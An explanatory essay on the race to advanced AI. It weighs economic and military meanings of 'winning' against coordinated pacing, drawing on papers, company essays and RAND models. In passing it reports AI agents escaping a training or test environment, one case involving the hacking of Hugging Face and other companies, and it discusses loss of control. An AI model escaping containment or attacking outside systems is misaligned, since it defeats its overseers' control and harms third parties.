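# What winning a race to advanced AI would mean, and the case for racing against the case for coordinated pacing

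## Who is competing, for what, and what pacing proposes instead

The "AI race" is the rivalry among companies, and among states, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind are in front, with Chinese developers some months behind. Politicians and executives who say their side must win often don't say what the winner would gain. During 2026, many of the people who build these systems began asking for a way to slow down together.

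Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The frontier is the most capable systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, so the United States restricts sales of the most advanced ones to China.

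Writers disagree about where AGI begins. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), sets the bar at the level of the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the security analysts Kahl and Mitre mean an AI that could outthink the smartest humans, which is close to what others call superintelligence. The former diplomat Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, doubts that there will be a definite moment of arrival. Two developers could therefore announce AGI a year apart and both be right by their own definitions, which would make it hard to say who got there first.

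Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next. It comes in degrees. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In what two Anthropic writers call "full recursive self-improvement", AI systems design their own successors, as Quartz (2026) explained. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation.

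An outside measure also shows acceleration but doesn't establish its cause. The research group Epoch AI, which scores models on a single capabilities index, found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. But Epoch dates the change to April 2024, which is too early to be the effect Amodei describes, and links it to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

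### Three contests under one name

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* looks at AI development through "three overlapping lenses: commercial, national, and human". This division is useful because the opponent is different under each lens.

AI companies compete with one another for customers, investment and staff. The sums are large, and Axios estimated that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on the AI story. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Murgia, 2026) traces a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models to the deep schism between OpenAI and Anthropic. A firm might also win something more extreme than market share. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about three endgames that the industry had discussed. In one of them, as reported in The Information's *Altman Describes Three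 Endgames for AI*, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which its rivals depend.

The United States also competes with China. Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races between them: to innovate at the frontier, to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, to spread it through the economy, to supply the rest of the world with AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should want to avoid. They think the United States has a narrow lead in the first and a far more precarious position in the others. Countries are also harder to compare than companies. Epoch AI's index lists the United Kingdom as the country for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google DeepMind model, although most people in Washington would count Google as an American company. The index gives the model a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range of nearly seven points,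 so a small lead on the index may not be real.

Finally, each developer is racing to make its own system safe before the system becomes too capable to control. This depends on progress in alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. If capability grows too far ahead of alignment, the result may be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system that pursues aims they did not intend. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment. A developer with no rivals could still fail to align its system in time, and the damage would extend beyond its own customers.

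The situation is hard because a good move in one contest can be a bad move in another. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, according to the company, stopping came "at a real competitive cost". Countries face the same trade-off. According to Axios, American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down on their own would give China the lead.

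### Whether there is a finish line

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish races from competitions, though everyday speech uses the words almost interchangeably. They write that a race has a clearly defined goal state, and that "there is no GDP race". Countries compete over the size of their economies, but none ever wins permanently, because the runner-up keeps its factories and can overtake the leader later.

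The two philosophers find only one goal state for AI, a decisive strategic advantage, which is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Without that possibility, losing would be much less frightening, since the other countries could at least jointly resist the leader and might catch up in time. By their definition, a state or company races to AGI if the wish to get there before others mainly drives its decisions about AI. A company that hurries because its customers want a better product is therefore not racing. In 2025 the two philosophers did not think a race to AGI was under way, despite the talk of one.

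Few technologies have had a finish line. Scott Alexander reviewed several technologies in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Thomas Edison, Karl Benz and Henry Ford grew rich, but nobody won electricity or the car in a way that changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had one or did not. America's monopoly was brief, but it was enough to matter because it began during the Second World War. Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, because a country in second place still has aircraft that are only slightly worse. A country two years behind in AI would have older models that still work.

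Alexander allowed one exception, in which AI reaches a threshold and then improves itself without limit. A country six months behind might then find overnight that its rival had several new branches of technology. He was sceptical, partly because compute limits how fast anyone can progress. He also pointed out that the developer in this scenario would have no chance to check the system between versions, so people who want to win that race have more reason than anyone to worry about alignment.

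His scepticism is somewhat less convincing now. In 2023 recursive self-improvement was a conjecture, but by September 2026 the head of a leading developer was describing its early stages at his own company. That makes it less safe to assume that a modest lead will stay modest. It does not establish that there will be an overnight jump, and a process that takes months would give a rival time to respond, copy or steal.

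The space race is a less useful comparison than its popularity suggests. Scott notes that orbit and the Moon landing were public milestones that gave people a sense of closure, whereas AI progress is continuous. Even in the space race, who won depends on the milestone, since the Soviet Union reached orbit first and the United States landed people on the Moon first.

An open-ended competition can matter enormously and tempt people to cut corners, but it gives them no reason to treat a delay of a few months as fatal. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is about whether the race to advanced AI does give them such a reason, which depends on what a lead would turn into.

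### What "winning" could mean

The table lists the main candidate definitions of winning. One of the few with a number came from David Sacks, as the White House's lead official on AI. Kahl and Mitre quote him as saying, "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The "stack" is everything from chips and data centres to the models that run on them.

| Meaning of winning | What one would measure | Difficulty with the measure |
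|---|---|---|
| First to AGI | The date on which a system matches capable humans across an agreed set of cognitive tasks; until then, scores on an index such as Epoch AI's | There is no agreed definition, and small leads fall within the margin of error |
| Market leadership | Shares of AI revenue and users; for a country, the growth in output that comes from using AI | The ranking can change with the next model |
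| Setting standards | The share of the world that runs on one country's chips, models and technical rules; Sacks's line is 80 percent | Countries can mix suppliers or switch |
| Military dominance | Whether rivals could still deter or resist the leader | Only a crisis or a war would test it fully |
| A safe transition to superintelligence | Whether people can still correct, restrain and shut down the most capable systems as capability grows | Good behaviour so far may not last |

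Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. Kahl and Mitre warn that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the broader contest because other countries had put AI to better use. Sacks's 80 percent threshold is not a finish in the philosophers' sense, since a share of 80 percent can fall to 60 percent a few years later. The last row differs from the others because every country could share a safe transition, or all of them could miss it, whereas only one party can be first or dominant.

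### Racing, pacing and pausing

Race framing is the view that AI development is a contest with a prize for finishing first, so speed takes priority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw two rules from it: avoid any regulation or self-restraint that would slow your own frontier development, and try to slow your competitors'. Chip export controls fit the second rule, but they also have support among people who don't want to race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to keep the controls while seeking an understanding with China on safety.

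Coordinated pacing means several developers or states deliberately hold frontier progress below its maximum speed without stopping it. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He expects progress to "still seem fast".

A pause, or moratorium, halts development above a stated threshold. The best-known recent call for one is a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, which sought a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work was safe and strong public support for it. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to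 believe nobody could build AI safely.

Pacing and a moratorium are less distinct than their names imply. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would require developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. A developer that could not show them would have to wait, so the pacing rule would work as a pause for that developer. The policies seem to differ mainly in their default, since pacing lets work continue unless a developer fails a condition, while a moratorium stops it until somebody lifts the ban.

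The word "pacing" also had a political use. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi credits the staff letter of July 2026 with separating "pacing" from older terms such as "pause" and "shutdown", and with asking only for preparation. People who doubted it was time to slow down could therefore still sign the letter.

### How the policy talk moved, 2024 to 2026

In its 2024 report the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. On 23 July 2025 the White House released an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title and more than 90 federal measures. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. According to Axios, it was the first frontier company to do so explicitly. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that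 its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, among others. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they were only about 4 percent of the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to a rough count that thezvi reproduces.

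In early September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws backed coordinated pacing in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, and *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies had joined him within two days. On 21 September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a common measure of progress based on how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlined legislation. It also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president,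 Greg Brockman, published their proposal for capability limits. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave Anthropic's own figures and his doubts about using the measure to set a limit.

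## Winning as an economic lead

The economic case for finishing first depends on a chain of events. The developer with the best model attracts the most customers, whose payments pay for more compute and whose usage data helps improve the model, which together produce the next lead. If the developer's home country also adopts AI faster than other countries, its economy grows faster than theirs, and the rest of the world builds on its technical standards. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in 2025 that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*.

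The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) makes this argument by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than everyone else. The comparison supports racing less than it seems to, because Germany and the United States industrialised after Britain and still caught up with it. The lasting gap was between countries that adopted the technology and countries that didn't.

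### How far ahead the leaders are

A lead has to last long enough for customers and revenue to follow. The US lead over China has usually been a matter of months. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, evaluated a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

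Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* is more favourable to China, reporting that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the gap as 2.7 percent. This doesn't contradict the other estimates, because a small gap in scores can take months of work to close.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the task. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, took first place in a ranking of front-end web coding, scoring 1,679 points to 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* also reported that K3 solved only about 39 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, where some American models came close to 90 percent. When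 government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network, it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A business can therefore get a Chinese product as good as any American one for website code, but not for hard mathematics.

If the frontier speeds up, a follower can also stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January, and by eight points on its index. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take almost seven months. The four-month lag and the eight-point gap are consistent if the frontier rose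 faster than usual in early 2026.

Something similar may be true of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), it took 93 days to match a level previously associated with a proprietary American model. On a different index, it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best system for its own research could have a longer lead than they show.

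### Why followers stay close

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line and that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too, because knowledge about AI leaks. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had released openly. Meta in turn reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

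Their most important example is o1, the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

Matching the product took longer than the four months it took to copy the method. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored about 139, above the small o1-mini of September 2024 (about 137) but below the full o1 that OpenAI released that December (about 143). The Chinese company Alibaba had a model at about 145 by July 2025, roughly seven months after the full o1. That lag is in line with the average, although the scores have uncertainty ranges of several points.

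Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is a more direct way to copy. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but a rival can distil them too if it can ask them enough questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around its access restrictions.

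Anthropic competes with the three companies it accused, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much those companies learned. Distillation also seems better suited to following a leader than to overtaking one, since the copying company learns from an existing model. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and according to The Decoder, K3's weak results on cyberattacks fit the accusation.

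Knowledge also spreads when companies hire one another's researchers, and spies can steal it. Arbel and Tokson consider AI models in private data centres easier targets than nuclear secrets in government facilities, and they mention at least one known breach of a major AI company.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits on computer chips. Both require enormous capital, industrial capacity and manufacturing skills that engineers learn on the job, so nobody can copy them from a paper. Advances in AI models, by contrast, spread through papers, paid access and hiring.

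The distinction is sound, but AI is only partly a technology that leaks. Training a frontier model takes advanced chips, and making those chips takes EUV machines, so part of the American lead depends on the technology that Arbel and Tokson use as their counterexample. They partly accept this. They say the lead before o1 came largely from compute and capital, and that o1 shifted the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. Hardware may be regaining importance. In late November 2026, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay the next model from the Chinese developer Z.AI until 2027 and stretch the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

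### From customers to market power

Even a long lead in models is worth little if customers leave as soon as a rival catches up. Social networks keep their users through network effects, becoming more valuable to each person as more people join. A chatbot's answers don't improve in this way when more people use it. Arbel and Tokson point out that many users switch between models for cost or convenience, and they cite a senior Google engineer's memo titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Kimi K3 fits their argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June 2026, in a general ranking of text models, at a 40 percent lower cost.

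No single company has taken over the market so far. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* lists at least eight firms competing over models, applications and business customers. The centre is sceptical of regulation and so has reason to emphasise competition, but the frequent changes at the top of the model rankings support its claim. Entry is expensive. Caixin Global reports that the Stanford report put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion. High costs may keep the number of frontier developers small, but they don't protect existing developers from each other's competition. Arbel and Tokson themselves say it is hard to know whether a developer could still gain a lasting advantage in cost, speed or the ability to work autonomously.

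A country loses less than a company does when customers switch providers, because someone who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic still pays an American firm. But if a country's firms compete with each other, most of the benefits may go to their customers, many of whom are abroad. The researcher Tom Davidson gives an example in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). American AI systems could show German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain. If several companies competed for the contract, the German manufacturer might keep most of the gain. The new robots would be in Germany in both cases.

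### Whether a lead could compound

The opposing argument is that the leader may grow faster than others can copy, even though knowledge leaks. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, say that such contests have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. In their illustration, an AI that is 5 percent better might bring its owner an extra 5 percent of world output, while one 10 percent better might bring 20 percent. Another small step is therefore worth the least when two rivals are almost level.

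Davidson explains how AGI might give an economic lead momentum. Economies have grown roughly exponentially, and if two grow at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. AGI could alter this by letting a country turn output directly into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which then produce more output. Its growth rate would rise as its economy grew.

Davidson illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the speed of growth. If one country starts out twice as large as another, the formula gives the larger one infinite output at a certain date. Halfway to that date, it is three times as large as its rival, and nine-tenths of the way there, it is 11 times as large. No real economy could follow the curve to the end, but a big gap could open before physical limits slowed growth.

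One objection Davidson considers is that other countries could trade freely with one another and grow as a bloc, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter, but he thinks AI could raise its share to around 70 percent, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. He also notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs, so a sudden break in trade might cut output to a third for a while. He answers that the leader would soon recover if economies were doubling every year or faster.

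Davidson takes copying much more seriously. He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block many profitable exports, and the effort might still fail. Davidson also considers seizing resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. He thinks this would lock in an existing advantage, but would create a new one only if a modest lead were enough to take nearly all of those resources.

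A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that Davidson overestimates how easily rivals could copy the leader. Once AI systems do the research, the commenter says, no human researcher will know the important secrets, so rivals will have nobody to hire or recruit as a spy. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or embargoed it. This is a good objection to Arbel and Tokson's examples, which all come from a period when people did the research. It is weaker against distillation, because a company that sells access to its AI still reveals the AI's outputs.

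Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used a mathematical model to work out when a lead compounds and when it fades. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their hardware. Each gap normally shrinks as the follower catches up, but wider use improves the technology through experience, and better technology encourages wider use.

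If chips are plentiful and AI doesn't improve itself, the lead grows when the product of these two feedbacks' strengths exceeds the product of the two catch-up rates. In one of Sytsma's examples, both feedbacks are 0.9 and both catch-up rates are 0.2. The products are 0.81 and 0.04, so a six-month head start compounds. In another, the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1 and both rates are 0.25. The products are 0.005 and 0.0625, so the lead disappears.

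Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table gives his results after 20 years, as percentages of runs.

| Head start | Gap tends to close | 100-fold income gap, if investment responds quickly | 100-fold income gap, if investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24 | 46 | 39 |
| 6 months | 20–22 | 53 | 45 |
| 12 months | 20–21 | 57 | 46 |
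| 24 months | 20–22 | 62 | 58 |

These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on assumed ranges. For lack of evidence, Sytsma let the two feedbacks take any value from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the product of the rates of catching up can't exceed about 0.11. These ranges made most runs likely to diverge. The length of the head start makes almost no difference to whether the gap closes, but that too follows from the mathematics, because in a linear model the feedbacks alone determine whether it closes. Many of the diverging runs are mild. Where the gap stayed below 100-fold, the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average.

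Nearly all the 100-fold gaps depended on recursive self-improvement, in which AI progress feeds on itself, and which was present in 96 percent of the runs with a gap that large. Another 80 runs reached it because the leader reinvested its income in hardware, and only two did so purely through the loop between wider use and better technology. The customers-and-data step in the usual story therefore contributes little by itself.

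Sytsma's upper estimate for self-improvement is about 0.5. Software progress doubles what developers can do with a given amount of compute about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale. If automated research made this progress four times as fast, it would add 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 to that rate. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI across the economy and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after copying, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 4.2, or about 0.5.

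Arbel and Tokson's examples suggest that much less than a quarter would survive. Yet even 5 percent would leave about 0.1, the value Sytsma uses to illustrate an intelligence explosion. The more doubtful assumption is that only the leader automates its research. Sytsma keeps the resulting advantage constant for 20 years, whereas Arbel and Tokson expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. Arbel and Tokson also expect diminishing returns, and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity, where China may have the advantage. If followers are only months behind, the leader would be the only one with self-improving systems for just those months, and progress would have to be extremely fast for that to produce a permanent lead.

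The cause of a lead also affects whether others can stop it. Sytsma simulated a follower that restricted the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader was five times richer. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of runs without self-improvement but in only about 12 percent of runs with it. These results assume that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

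### Adoption against invention

A country can also fall behind by using AI too slowly, which could matter more than a lag in its models. Suppose AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, a common benchmark for explosive growth. A country seven months behind the leader in every respect would be about 14 percent poorer than the leader at any given time, a real loss but far short of domination. A country ten years behind would have about one-fourteenth of the leader's income. Lags in models are usually measured in months, but factories, hospitals and government offices can take years to change how they work.

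Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, published a model based on the same effect. In the model, the leading economy is like a cyclist who reaches a downhill stretch first, so a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. In the central scenario, slow adoption leaves average incomes in developing countries at about a fifth of what they would be without the delay.

Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* is more pessimistic about adoption alone, arguing that countries without their own frontier AI could permanently lose the ability to compete, even if they can buy access. But the United States and China would both have their own frontier AI, so the argument is a reason for each to have a frontier industry, and a much weaker reason to have it a few months before the other.

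Kahl and Mitre doubt that first-mover advantage, the benefit of reaching a capability before a rival, will be decisive as frontier models become more accessible. They see China ahead in applying AI to physical industry. It leads the world in installing industrial robots and is pioneering "dark factories" that run around the clock without human workers. The United States doesn't have a secure advantage in invention either. About 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

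China's open-weight models are also competing to become the technical standard. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how low prices and free downloads spread Chinese models, whose users then help to improve them. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest family of derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A country can therefore set a standard with models that aren't the best in the world.

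China may not earn much from giving its AI models away. A company that does this gives up some of the revenue it would have used to buy more compute, and customers who have downloaded the model can keep using it even if relations with the supplier break down. American companies that sell access keep the income and can withdraw the service, but they leave poorer customers to their Chinese rivals. Distrust may also divide the market. In 2025 Axios argued that cultural and language differences would keep the United States and its allies from switching to Chinese suppliers, even if Chinese AI were better. If China is equally unwilling to depend on American AI, neither country is likely to reach the 80 percent share that Sacks called winning.

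## Winning as military dominance

A country that loses the economic contest may be poorer, but it can still defend itself. People who treat a delay of a few months as fatal usually fear that the winner could take away that ability. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. The advantage required depends on the period. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also be much harder than destruction. The United States and Russia could each destroy the other, but neither can dominate the other because the country attacked could strike back.

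Commenters on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, debated whether America's early nuclear monopoly met the definition. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

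In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's armed forces even if its productivity rose 1,000-fold. Leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller increase. Christiano thought AI could give a decisive advantage if its capabilities rose very fast, especially if the rise surprised most of the world. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

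### From a research lead to a disarmed rival

For a lead in AI to become military dominance, several steps have to happen before the rival catches up or interferes. The leading country automates its AI research. Recursive self-improvement then speeds up into an intelligence explosion, which turns a small lead into a very large one. The resulting systems design weapons or defences that the rival can't counter, and the leader builds enough of them to disarm the rival.

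*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why speed matters for military dominance. If military capability rose gradually, rivals could build their own systems and stay roughly level, or see defeat coming and attack while they still could. The new weapons would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities still has its main defence.

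A short lead in AI could amount to years of military research, but it would speed up the delivery of finished weapons by less. Suppose automation makes research ten times faster. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old rate. But factories and tests may not speed up nearly as much. If a new weapon needs five years of research and two years of building, testing and training, and only the research speeds up, the total falls from seven years to two and a half, which is 2.8 times faster.

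If the rival automates its research six months after the leader does, the leader will by then have a finished design but no weapons. If both then work at the same pace, the leader will have the weapons six months before the rival does. Robots could shorten the building stage, though somebody would have to build the robots first. Cyberweapons are the main exception, since they need no factory.

The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs production lines and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. He suggests that the biggest military gains may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient, which need not be the country that reached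 AGI first.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Fearon mainly argues that AGI would not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its armed forces and economy, or on its allies. Today, North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. So even enormous economic growth would not let the winner of an AI race conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

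To escape this situation, the winner would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards. The first option means finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and hitting them all at about the same time, in an attack that nobody can rehearse under real conditions.

Even a very accurate attacker has poor odds of destroying every weapon. Suppose there are 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent each, at least one weapon still survives in about one attempt in ten, and one may be enough to destroy a city.

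A cyberattack on the command system could disable many weapons at once, so the weapons' chances of surviving might not be independent. Fearon answers that countries can cut these systems off from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. He also expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow up with physical strikes or overthrow the target's government.

He thinks missile defence would be even harder. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, decoys are cheap, and a desperate country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids missile defences, apparently in part because it was worried about American defences.

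Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the decisive advantage would come less from any one weapon than from the ability to develop and field new ones faster than anyone else. This is a serious reply to Fearon, because many of his countermeasures also take time. A rival that waited for the intelligence explosion before redesigning its submarines or command system could be too late.

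Fearon objects to assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If AI could brainwash a country's leaders, for example, he admits he doesn't know what anyone could do about it. But he doesn't think racing for such powers would make much sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

Fearon's argument seems persuasive for countries whose nuclear forces are already dispersed and well protected. It is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally. It also doesn't rule out smaller victories, and Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If AI made existing deterrents look less secure, countries might build more weapons or adopt riskier ways of controlling them.

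### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the RAND collection, argues that faster development could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when countries are unsure what their rivals can do or intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick transition would shorten that period, and AGI could then help leaders forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

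Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as published test results and the amount of compute in use, but a race gives each side reasons to hide this information. Kreps concedes that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is dangerous. He notes that nuclear deterrence took years of strategic thinking and diplomacy to become somewhat stable, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks or months. He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people can intervene. Faster progress would shorten the uncertain period, but it would also give leaders less time to find out what their rivals could do. There is little reason to expect the risk to fall without much more openness than a race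 encourages.

### What the winner would do next

Suppose a country reaches AGI first, with its rival a year behind. The blogger Gwern asks in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* what the leader would do with that year. If it simply enjoyed faster economic growth, the rival would soon have AGI too. The rival would probably speed up, since it would know that AGI was possible and have a system to copy or steal.

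Gwern considers several other plans. The winner could hack the rival's AI projects on a massive scale, or seek a United Nations ban on other countries' AGI and enforce it with air strikes. Either plan might preserve the lead, but both would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. The winner could also share or license the technology in return for peace, but that would give up the lead.

Permanent dominance therefore requires the winner to stop its rival from ever catching up. The rival could rebuild its data centres after a successful attack, so the winner would have to keep watching and be ready to attack again for as long as the rival had the skills and industry to start over. For a country the size of China, that would be close to a permanent occupation or blockade.

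Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the same question once they knew that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programmes. The American bomb made the Soviet Union want its own. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured bombing Moscow at once, which could in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it. Gwern also rejects the answer that AGI will think of a plan, because a cleverer adviser doesn't help if the government refuses to carry out the only plans that would work.

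A year's lead could still help the leader bargain or make its own systems safer. But a government that wants a lead for those purposes needs a plan for turning it into an agreement before the lead runs out.

### Why the runner-up might attack first

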